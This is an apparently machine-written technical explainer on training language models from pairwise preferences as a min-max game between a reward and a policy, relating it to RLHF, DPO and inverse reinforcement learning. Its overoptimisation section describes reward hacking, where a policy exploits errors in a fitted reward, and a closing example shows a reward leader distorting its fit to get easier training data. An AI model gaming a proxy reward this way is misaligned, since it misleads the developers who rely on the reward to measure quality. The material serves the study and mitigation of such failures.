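# Learning a policy from pairwise preferences as a min-max game between a reward and a policy, and its relation to inverse reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization

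## Background: preferences, rewards and policies

Learning from pairwise preferences is a family of methods for training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people can tell which of two outputs they prefer. Its best-known use is in chat assistants. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes similar answers more likely. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a scoring function, called the reward, to the comparisons and then train the model to score highly on it.

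The same task can also be formulated as a single optimisation problem with two players, one choosing the reward and the other choosing the model's behaviour. The first stage of RLHF fits the reward without considering what behaviour the second stage will produce from it. In the two-player version, the choice of reward can depend on that behaviour.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y. It builds the response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" can be one token or split into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the response gives the probability of the whole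 response, π(y | x). The rule π that assigns these probabilities is called a policy.

The term *policy* comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent such as a robot repeatedly takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The value of a policy is the average total reward over its trajectories. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat a language model as a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the entire response is the action. One could instead treat each token as an action and the response as a trajectory. The one-step view is enough for most of what follows, since annotators judge whole responses.

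*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "wins") and the other response y_l (l for "loses"). It does not include scores or any other measure of how much better the preferred response was.

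### From comparisons to a reward

To get scores out of such records one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose a reward function r gives each response a number r(x, y). The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

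The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half, a large positive difference into nearly 1 and a large negative one into nearly 0. One justification, which Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of choice, is that the annotator perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is skewed and bell-shaped, the result is exactly the formula above. This is a fairly strong modelling assumption about people because it places every response to a prompt on a single scale.

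Fitting the reward means choosing r so that the recorded choices look as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the preference loss,

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with the average running over all recorded comparisons. Take a prompt with two responses to which r gives 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first response with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If the annotator did choose it, the comparison contributes −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13 to the average. If the annotator chose the other one, it contributes about 2.13.

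Adding 100 to both rewards makes them 103 and 101, but the difference is still 2, the prediction is still 0.88 and the loss does not change. The same holds for any constant, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first prompt got the better answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same policy in the second stage of training.

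Adding a term c(x) to the reward has no effect on calculations that use only reward differences for the same x, but it matters when a formula contains the reward itself. Chi and colleagues point out that it raises the best attainable value by the average of c(x), although both rewards fit the data equally well. A training objective that favours rewards with low value, or with high value, could therefore improve without limit by shifting the reward by a constant. Any such objective has to fix the reward's zero point, for instance by subtracting the reward of a baseline policy.

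### Two-stage training and its exact solution

In practice the procedure starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of responses, annotators compare them, and a second network learns the reward by minimising the preference loss. That network is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The second stage then holds r fixed and looks for the policy that maximises

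E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

Here E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref cannot. The weight β > 0 sets how strongly π is penalized for diverging from π_ref. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest fitted score, and that score may be badly wrong if the reward model was trained only on ordinary responses.

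This problem has an exact solution, and almost everything later depends on it. Fix a prompt, and define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) and π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities π_r sum to one, so π_r is a legitimate policy. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x).

Substitute this for r in the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

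E_π[r] − β·KL(π, π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π_r).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when π = π_r. The optimal policy is therefore π_r, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), and its value is β·log Z(x). With many prompts, the same argument applies to each prompt, and the optimal value is the average of β·log Z(x) over prompts.

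The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the average of that factor over the responses the reference policy produces. A large Z means that the reference policy produces high-reward responses often enough to raise this average. The quantity β·log Z behaves like a soft maximum of the reward. It lies between the average reward under π_ref and the highest reward of any response that π_ref can produce, and β determines where in this range it falls.

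The earlier numbers show this. Let the two responses have rewards 3 and 1, and let the reference policy choose each half the time.

| β | Probability of the better response under π_r | Optimal value β·log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.43 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | 2.93 |

A large penalty keeps the policy close to an even split and the value close to the average reward of 2. A small penalty gives a value near the maximum of 3. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the middle column but would add 100 to every entry in the last column.

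The policy is hard to compute from the formula because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the figure Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are more than 10^510 possible 100-token responses. Developers therefore approximate π_r by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model step by step, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

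Two other methods also relate rewards to policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are examples of expert behaviour without comparisons, and looks for a reward that would explain them.

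### Overoptimisation

The weak point of two-stage training is that the second stage maximises the fitted reward as if it were accurate everywhere. The fitted reward is reasonably reliable on responses like those that annotators compared. Elsewhere it is a guess, and some of the guesses will be too high. Maximising the reward moves probability towards the responses it overrates. Past some point the fitted reward keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls, which is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, trace it to poor coverage, meaning that the policy ends up producing responses unlike the ones in the data, where the comparisons give little information about the true reward.

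The paper gives a small example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. The preference loss depends only on r(a) − r(b), so r(c) can take any value without changing the loss. Suppose the fitted reward is exactly right about a and b but gives c a score of 3, and the reference policy has probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. With β = 1, the formula for π_r raises the probability of c, the worst response, from 0.1 to 0.51. The average fitted reward rises from 0.98 to 1.92, while the average true reward falls from 0.68 to 0.40. Halving β raises the probability of c to 0.90.

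The effect is hard to measure on real models because doing so would require fresh human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels, optimised policies against the fitted models, and evaluated the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted score, the curve had the form a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the fitted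 models were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty, like the one in the second stage, did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Its effect resembled stopping the training early. They warn that this could depend on their training settings, but it fits the toy example, where the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the score of c.

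*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far a policy can safely be optimized to the amount of data. In a simplified model where true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, the paper proves that M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow an improvement of at most roughly the order of √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K limits the improvement, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter.

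The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest fitted model, the √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. Steeply diminishing returns are therefore well supported in this setting, where the labels came from a model rather than from people, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain.

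### Best responses in a two-player game

In game theory, a min-max game has two players whose choices together determine one number. The reward player picks a row of the table below and tries to make the number small, while the policy player picks a column and tries to make it large.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 2 | 4 |

A player's best response is its best option given the other player's choice. The policy player's best response to Reward 1 is Policy A, which gives 3, while Policy B would give 1. Its best response to Reward 2 is Policy B, which gives 4. The reward player's best response is Reward 2 against Policy A and Reward 1 against Policy B.

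We evaluate "min over rewards, max over policies" from the inside out. We first take the maximum of each row, which assumes that the policy player will give a best response. This gives 3 for Reward 1 and 4 for Reward 2. We then take the minimum of these, which is 3, so a reward player who expects a best response chooses Reward 1. The reward player would get the 1 in the same row only if the policy player chose badly.

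In preference training, the table has a row for every possible reward and a column for every possible policy, far too many to list. But if each cell contains the expected reward minus the KL penalty, we already know the maximum of every row. The policy player's best response to a reward r is π_r, which achieves a value of β·log Z, averaged over prompts.

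## The game: one objective, two players

In the two-player version of preference training, the reward player and the policy player share a single objective:

min over r, max over π of L(r) + η·[E_π r − E_base r − β·KL(π, π_ref)].

L(r) is the preference loss, E_π r is the average reward under the policy π, and E_base r is the average reward under a fixed baseline policy π_base. The averages, including the one inside the KL penalty, also run over prompts. The expression in brackets is the value term, and η > 0 is its weight.

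The reward player chooses r from some class of reward functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent, to minimize the total. The policy player chooses π to maximize it. It can choose any policy that gives only responses π_ref could also produce, since any other policy would incur an infinite penalty.

Neither L(r) nor E_base r depends on π. The policy player therefore faces the same problem as in the second stage of RLHF, which is to maximise E_π r − β·KL(π, π_ref), and its best response is the same policy π_r, proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). This is true for every baseline and every η > 0. The game differs from RLHF only in how it chooses r. If we put in the value of the best response, the reward player has to minimise

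L(r) + η·[β·log Z − E_base r],

with log Z averaged over prompts. The first stage of RLHF minimises L(r) alone.

The form of the game varies between papers. Liu and colleagues begin with the opposite order, max over π and then min over r, which finds the policy that does best against a reward chosen to make it look bad. They then move to the min-max order because it is easier to solve, and prove that the two orders give the same policy under conditions on the class of rewards. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) starts from reward fitting and adds the best attainable value as a regulariser, which directly gives the min-max order. It sums the loss over N comparisons instead of averaging it, so its weight α equals N·η. Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often reverse all the signs, so the reward player maximises the expert's advantage over the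 learner and the policy player minimises it. This swaps min and max but doesn't change the solution.

### What the baseline and the two weights do

The baseline sets the reward's zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Without it, the reward player could lower the objective without limit by subtracting a constant from every score. The baseline prevents this because the subtraction lowers E_base r and E_π r equally, so the shift cancels, even if the amount subtracted differs between prompts.

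*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents the method of Cen and colleagues, calls the baseline the "calibration policy" and the value term the "calibrated value function". Their 2024 paper allows only rewards whose average under the calibration policy is zero, instead of using subtraction. This is equivalent because one can shift any reward by a constant to meet that condition.

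The cancellation also works when a policy takes many actions in sequence, although rewards that differ by more than a constant can then explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, in the class of rewards it considers, switching between such rewards changes every policy's value by the same amount. The difference between two policies' values is therefore well defined even though the reward is not. This requires that both policies act in the same environment and that both calculations discount future rewards at the same rate.

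Subtracting a baseline also limits how far the value term can fall. The policy player can always copy the baseline, which makes the two average rewards equal and the value term −β·KL(π_base, π_ref). The best response does at least as well, so the value term cannot fall below this floor for any reward. The floor is finite if π_ref can produce every response that π_base produces, and it is zero if the baseline is π_ref itself.

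The word "baseline" has another common meaning in reinforcement learning. As *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes, algorithms that improve a policy from sampled responses often subtract a learned baseline from the reward, which reduces the noise in their updates without introducing bias. In the game, the choice of baseline does not change the policy player's best response to a given reward, but it affects which reward the reward player chooses and, through that reward, the final policy.

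As in RLHF, the weight β sets how far the policy moves from π_ref for a given reward. The weight η determines how much extra preference loss the reward player will accept for a given reduction in the value term. One can get a similar effect with a hard limit, letting the reward player use any reward whose preference loss is within some margin of the minimum. Cen and colleagues show that the penalty corresponds to such a limit, with a margin that depends on the weight and on the policy.

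### Why the reward player opposes the policy

The reward is meant to describe what people prefer, but the reward player also chooses it to lower the policy's value. This counters overoptimisation, in which most of the damage comes from reward errors that favour the policy. Lowering the policy's value removes those errors where the comparisons allow it.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) describes this as a contest over relative performance. The baseline is the policy that collected the data, so E_π r − E_base r measures how much better the new policy is than the baseline according to r. The policy player tries to increase this difference and the reward player tries to reduce it. If the policy beats the baseline under the least favourable reward consistent with the data, it also beats it under every other consistent reward,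 including the true reward if that is among them.

How the reward player does this can be seen by changing one score at a time. Fix a prompt and raise r(y) for a single response y by a small amount ε. From the definition of Z, β·log Z rises by ε·π_r(y), because the derivative of β·log Z with respect to r(y) is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is π_r(y). The baseline's average reward rises by ε·π_base(y). The value term therefore changes at the rate

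π_r(y) − π_base(y).

The reward player gains by lowering the score of any response that the policy produces more often than the baseline does, and raising the score of any that the policy produces less often. The preference loss penalizes these changes when they contradict the recorded comparisons. If a response appears in no comparison, this penalty does not apply, and the reward player keeps adjusting the score until the policy produces the response exactly as often as the baseline does.

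That last statement assumes the reward player can set each score separately. In a neural network, the scores of similar responses change together, so comparisons between some responses also constrain the scores of others.

### Three responses, one of them never compared

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Annotators have compared a with b many times and preferred a in 75% of cases, but they have never compared c with either.

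Write d for r(a) − r(b). The preference loss is

L(r) = −0.75·log σ(d) − 0.25·log σ(−d).

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75, which means d = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Two-stage training finds this difference but leaves r(c) undetermined, so c's score depends on how the reward model generalises.

Suppose it scores c one point above a. Because π_ref is uniform and β = 1, the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(r). Relative to a, the weights are 1 for a, 1/3 for b and e ≈ 2.72 for c, which add up to about 4.05. The policy therefore gives c, which nobody has judged, a probability of 2.72/4.05 ≈ 0.67, while a gets 0.25 and b gets 0.08.

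If the baseline π_base always answers a, the policy produces c more often than the baseline does, so the reward player lowers r(c). Doing so does not worsen the fit to any comparison, and the probability of c goes to 0. There is no best r(c), since a lower score is always slightly better for the reward player. Liu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and some bound R. With R = 5 and η = 0.1, r(c) would stop at 0, r(a) would be 5, and c would keep a probability of about 0.005.

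Next comes r(a). Raising it changes the preference loss at the rate σ(d) − 0.75 and the value term at the rate π(a) − π_base(a). The objective is convex in the scores, so it is at its minimum where the two effects balance:

σ(d) − 0.75 + η·[π(a) − π_base(a)] = 0.

With c gone, the policy chooses only between a and b, and since its probabilities are proportional to exp(r), π(a) = σ(d). The baseline always answers a, so π_base(a) = 1. Substituting both gives

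π(a) − 0.75 + η·[π(a) − 1] = 0, so π(a) = (0.75 + η)/(1 + η).

At η = 0.1 this is 0.85/1.1 ≈ 0.773, and at η = 1 it is 1.75/2 = 0.875. As η grows without limit, π(a) approaches 1 and the policy approaches the baseline.

The following table shows the reward player's trade-off at η = 0.1. The value term is what the policy player gets from its best response.

| Reward | Preference loss | Value term | Total at η = 0.1 |
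|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1.10, c one point above a | 0.562 | 0.300 | 0.592 |
| d = 1.10, c far below a | 0.562 | −0.811 | 0.481 |
| d = 1.22, c far below a | 0.564 | −0.841 | 0.480 |

The first two rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so two-stage training gives no basis for choosing between them, but the value term clearly separates them. The third reward fits slightly worse than the second. It predicts that annotators prefer a in 77.3% of comparisons, when they did so in 75%. The reward player still does better with the third reward because the value term is 0.030 lower, which improves the objective by 0.0030 at η = 0.1, while the loss is only 0.0014 higher.

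The value term determines the score of c, about which the comparisons contain no information, but it also distorts the well-measured score difference between a and b. The balance equation limits this distortion. Because two probabilities can differ by at most 1, the predicted preference for a over b can differ from the observed 75% by at most η, but the effect on r(c) has no such limit.

A larger β widens the reward gap between a and b but moves the policy closer to an even split. The policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(r/β), so with c gone π(a) is σ(d/β) instead of σ(d). With a still the baseline, η = 0.1 and β = 10, the reward predicts that annotators prefer a in 79.7% of comparisons, but the policy gives a a probability of only 0.534. With β = 0.1, the prediction is almost exactly 75% and the policy gives a a probability of more than 0.999. When β is small, the policy matches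 the baseline by itself, so the reward player gains nothing from widening the gap. When β is large, the policy stays well short of the baseline, and the reward player continues to gain from a wider gap until the preference loss offsets the gain.

### The baseline decides what happens where data are missing

Now return to β = 1 and use π_ref as the baseline. The reward player adjusts r(c) until the policy produces c as often as the baseline does, so π(c) = 1/3. The other two responses share the remaining 2/3. Let q be the fraction of it that goes to a, so that π(a) = 2q/3 and σ(d) = q. The balance equation becomes

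q − 0.75 + η·[2q/3 − 1/3] = 0, so q = (0.75 + η/3)/(1 + 2η/3).

At η = 0.1, q ≈ 0.734, and the policy gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.490, 0.177 and 0.333. With the other baseline, they were 0.773, 0.227 and 0. The comparisons, the reference policy and both weights are the same in the two cases, so the change of baseline alone moves a third of the probability from a and b to c.

The choice of baseline varies between papers. Liu and colleagues require that the dataset cover the baseline's responses, and their experiments use the distribution of preferred responses. Cen and colleagues suggest either that distribution or π_ref for training on a fixed dataset. Kang and Oh use the policy that collected the data. Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains in rounds with fresh comparisons and uses the previous round's policy as the baseline. Jia's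 objective has no KL penalty, and it restricts the reward player to rewards whose likelihood is close to the maximum. The policy then has to improve on the previous round's policy under the least favourable of these rewards.

The three-response example shows how much the choice matters. Each entry in the next table lists the probabilities of a, b and c. The data-collecting policy produces a and b equally often and never produces c.

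| Baseline | η close to 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.773, 0.227, 0 | 0.875, 0.125, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Preferred responses | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 |
| Data-collecting policy | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.727, 0.273, 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.500, 0.500, 0 |
| π_ref | 0.500, 0.167, 0.333 | 0.490, 0.177, 0.333 | 0.433, 0.233, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

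The row for preferred responses is the same throughout because this baseline produces a in 75% of cases and b in 25%. The undistorted reward gives the same policy once c is gone, so the reward player cannot gain by distorting the fit. This match depends on the uniform reference policy and on β = 1. With other settings, this baseline would distort the fit too, though it would still eliminate c.

The last column shows that a very large η turns training into imitation of the baseline. For a response that nobody has compared, this happens at every η. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* says that, on fixed datasets, the effect is to push the policy towards the calibration policy. It also warns that a fixed baseline determines which reward differences get the most emphasis, and can hinder exploration, when training collects new comparisons and the value term has the opposite sign.

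A baseline that never produces c is a good choice if c is bad but not if c is good. Suppose the true rewards of a and b are 1.10 and 0, which agrees with the comparisons, and consider two possible true rewards for c.

| Training method | Probability of c | Average true reward if c is worth −1 | Average true reward if c is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, c scored one point above a | 0.67 | −0.40 | 1.61 |
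| Game with baseline a, η = 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Game with baseline π_ref, η = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The comparisons are equally compatible with both columns, so a developer cannot use them to determine which one applies. With a as the baseline, the result does not depend on which column applies, but the policy never produces c, even if c is the best response. With π_ref as the baseline, the policy keeps producing c as often as it did before training. That is reasonable if the reference model is already careful about the kinds of response that annotators have not seen, and risky if it is not. In two-stage training, the treatment of c depends on how the reward model generalises.

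The example has only one unseen response, but a language model has an enormous number for every prompt. Most are nonsense to which π_ref gives almost no probability, and for those both baselines lead to nearly the same policy. The choice of baseline matters most for responses that the reference model produces fairly often but the dataset does not cover.

### What remains of the value term when η is small

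As η goes to 0, only L(r) is left, and the game turns into two-stage training if the comparisons determine the reward up to a shift for each prompt. If several different rewards fit the comparisons equally well, the value term still determines which one is selected, however small its weight.

To see why, write V(r) for the value term under the policy player's best response, and let r_η be the reward that minimises L(r) + η·V(r). Take any reward r₀ that minimises the preference loss alone. Because r_η minimises the sum,

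L(r_η) + η·V(r_η) ≤ L(r₀) + η·V(r₀).

No reward has a lower preference loss than r₀, so L(r_η) ≥ L(r₀), and the inequality can hold only if V(r_η) ≤ V(r₀). This is true for every η > 0. Rearranging the same inequality also gives

L(r_η) − L(r₀) ≤ η·[V(r₀) − V(r_η)].

V is at least −β·KL(π_base, π_ref), so the bracket on the right stays bounded and the right-hand side goes to 0 as η does. In the limit, the reward player fits the comparisons as well as possible and, among the rewards that do so, picks one with the lowest value term.

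If the best-fitting reward is unique up to a shift, the small-η limit of the game is ordinary two-stage training. The reward is not unique in the three-response example, so two-stage training can give c any probability between 0 and 1, with a and b sharing the rest in a ratio of 3 to 1. The baseline determines which of these outcomes the game produces in the small-η limit. The probability of c is 0 when the baseline is a, and 1/3 when it is π_ref.

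If η is exactly 0, the objective no longer depends on the policy, so every policy gives the same value and r(c) is again undetermined. To recover two-stage training, we must separately require the policy to maximise the fitted reward minus the KL penalty.

If the reward player could set every score separately, the best fit would be unique only if comparisons linked all the responses to each prompt, directly or through other responses. Real datasets fall far short of this. The larger of the two that Liu and colleagues use has about 60,000 prompts, and each prompt has far more possible responses than annotators could compare. In practice, a neural network computes all the scores from the same parameters, which narrows the choice of reward because comparisons on one prompt affect the scores on another. Even so, networks with different parameters can fit the same comparisons about equally well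 but give different scores to responses unlike those in the data.

Researchers also use small values of η. In their theoretical analyses of fixed datasets, Liu and colleagues and Cen and colleagues let η shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows. In experiments on two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Liu and colleagues chose η = 0.005. With that weight and a as the baseline, the formula gives π(a) = 0.755/1.005 ≈ 0.751 in the three-response example. This barely distorts the 75% preference, but the probability of c still goes to 0.

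This describes the exact solution, and training may stop well before reaching it. The value term pushes r(c) down at a rate of η·π(c), which is small when η is 0.005 and shrinks further as c becomes rarer. After a limited number of training steps, r(c) could therefore retain much of its initial value.

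## Who moves first, and how the game is solved

In the min-max order used so far, the reward player moves first and the policy player answers with its best response, π_r. Protection against overoptimisation calls for the max-min order, where the policy player moves first and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result over all the rewards the other player might choose. Solving the easier min-max problem provides this guarantee only if both orders lead to the same policy.

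### Why the order can matter

Write f(r, π) for the whole objective, the preference loss L(r) plus η times the value term. For any reward r′ and any policy π′,

min over r of f(r, π′) ≤ f(r′, π′) ≤ max over π of f(r′, π).

The left side does not depend on r′ and the right side does not depend on π′. We can therefore choose the π′ that makes the left side largest and the r′ that makes the right side smallest, which gives

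max over π, min over r of f(r, π) ≤ min over r, max over π of f(r, π).

Max-min never exceeds min-max, because whoever moves second can adapt to the other's choice. The difference between the two values is the duality gap.

A game with one prompt and two actions shows how large the gap can be. The reward player can choose (1, 0), which gives 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, or (0, 1), which does the reverse. The game has no KL penalty, baseline or preference loss. A policy that takes the first action with probability p has expected reward p under (1, 0) and 1 − p under (0, 1).

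If the policy player moves first, the reward player picks the reward that gives the policy the lower score. The policy player's best choice is then p = 1/2, which guarantees the max-min value of 1/2. If the reward player moves first, the policy player always takes the action worth 1, so the min-max value is 1 whichever reward was picked. The min-max solution also gives a bad policy. Since both rewards lead to the same value, the reward player may pick (1, 0), and the policy that always takes the first action in response scores 0 under (0, 1).

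Adding a third candidate, the mixture (1/2, 1/2), closes the gap. Every policy scores 1/2 under it, so a reward player who moves first can hold the policy player to 1/2. But every policy is also a best response to the mixture, including the one that always takes the first action, so solving the min-max problem still doesn't single out the safe policy. A KL penalty does if the reference policy splits evenly between the actions, because the even split is then the only best response to (1/2, 1/2) for any β > 0.

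Without the mixture, the penalty shrinks the gap but does not close it:

| β | Max-min | Min-max | Average reward under (0, 1) of the policy tuned to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.931 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.475 |

### When the two orders agree

Liu and colleagues prove that the order of play does not change the result under conditions that match these two repairs. The class of rewards must be compact, which for a finite list of scores means closed and bounded. Otherwise the reward player may have no best choice, as happened in the previous section with the score of response c, which was never compared.

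The objective must also be convex-like in r. This means that for any two rewards r₁ and r₂ in the class and any weight α between 0 and 1, the class contains a reward r₃ with

f(r₃, π) ≤ α·f(r₁, π) + (1 − α)·f(r₂, π) for every policy π.

Any convex class meets this condition, since r₃ can be the weighted average of r₁ and r₂. The value term is linear in r and the preference loss is convex, so the objective at the average is never larger than the right-hand side. For example, rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, with bounded weights, form a convex class. The class containing only (1, 0) and (0, 1) does not meet the condition. The class of three doesn't meet it either but still has no gap, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

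The set of policies that give probability only to responses π_ref can produce is convex, and f is concave in π because the KL penalty enters with a minus sign. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then gives max-min = min-max.

Let r̂ be the min-max reward and π̂ the max-min policy. Then f(r̂, π̂) is at least min over r of f(r, π̂), which is the max-min value, and at most max over π of f(r̂, π), which is the min-max value. If there is no gap between these values, f(r̂, π̂) equals both. Neither player can then gain by changing alone, so (r̂, π̂) is a saddle point and π̂ is a best response to r̂. The KL penalty makes f strictly concave in π, so the only best response to r̂ is π_r̂, and π̂ must equal it. The best response to the min-max reward therefore also solves the max-min problem, at least on prompts that can occur in training.

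### What neural networks leave of the result

Reward models are neural networks, and a set of networks of one fixed size is generally not convex. A network twice as wide can compute the average of two networks' scores, but one of the original size usually cannot. Compactness is easier to ensure, since bounding the weights is enough. Policies have a similar problem with convexity. Choosing between two language models by coin flip gives a valid policy, but usually not one that a single model of the same size can represent. Training also finds only an approximate best response.

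The inequality between the two orders survives all this, but the equality may not. For a reward class with a gap, one can still bound how far apart the two policies are, as long as the policy player can choose freely. The exact solution in the background section implies that using π instead of π_r̂ against r̂ costs the policy player ηβ·KL(π, π_r̂). For the max-min policy π̂, this cost cannot exceed the duality gap δ, so

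KL(π̂, π_r̂) ≤ δ/(ηβ).

In the two-action game with β = η = 1, both sides of the bound equal 0.12. The bound is much weaker when the weights are small. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, the right-hand side is 2,000 times the gap.

The gap is small if the networks nearly form a convex class. Suppose that for every weighted average of rewards in the class, some network matches its scores to within ε. Replacing the average by the network changes any score difference by at most 2ε. The preference loss and the value term each change by at most that much, so the gap is at most 2(1 + η)ε. Large networks may achieve a small ε, but this has to be checked empirically. For a neural reward model, the theorem is a good reason to try the min-max order, but the protection still needs testing.

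### Stackelberg and bilevel games

So far, one player has maximised and the other has minimised the same objective, which makes the game zero-sum. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower gives its best response, and each may have its own objective. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the follower's problem is a constraint on the leader's.

Separate objectives change how a leader should compute its gradient. Suppose the policy leads. A small change in the policy alters the leader's payoff directly, and also indirectly, because the follower will choose a different reward. In a zero-sum game, the indirect effect is zero to first order. The follower has already chosen the reward that minimises the leader's payoff, so the derivative of that payoff with respect to the reward is zero. This derivative may not be zero if the reward is at the edge of its allowed range,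 but a small change in the policy typically leaves such a reward in place. Each player can therefore treat the other as fixed when computing its gradient. When the objectives differ, the indirect effect generally remains, and a leader that ignores it follows the wrong gradient.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, let the reward player move first. This player minimises the preference loss on pairs sampled from the policy, subject to the policy being optimal for the reward. The objective has no value term, so the reward player is only trying to predict preferences accurately. This is ordinary two-stage training when the dataset is fixed, but when new pairs are sampled as the policy changes, the reward influences its own training data.

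That influence can distort the reward. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, with a reference policy that chooses each equally often, β = 1, and annotators who prefer a to b 90% of the time. The policy samples both members of each pair independently, so some pairs contain the same response twice, and each of these has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. A reward that correctly predicts the 90% preference leads to a policy that chooses response a 90% of the time. Only 18% of pairs then contain both responses, and the average loss is 0.627. A reward that predicts a 75% preference raises the share of such pairs to 37.5% and lowers the average loss to 0.582. The leader does better by understating the preference because the resulting policy generates pairs that are easier to predict. Discarding identical pairs removes the distortion in this example, but with more than two possible responses, the reward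 could still favour a policy whose pairs are easy to judge.

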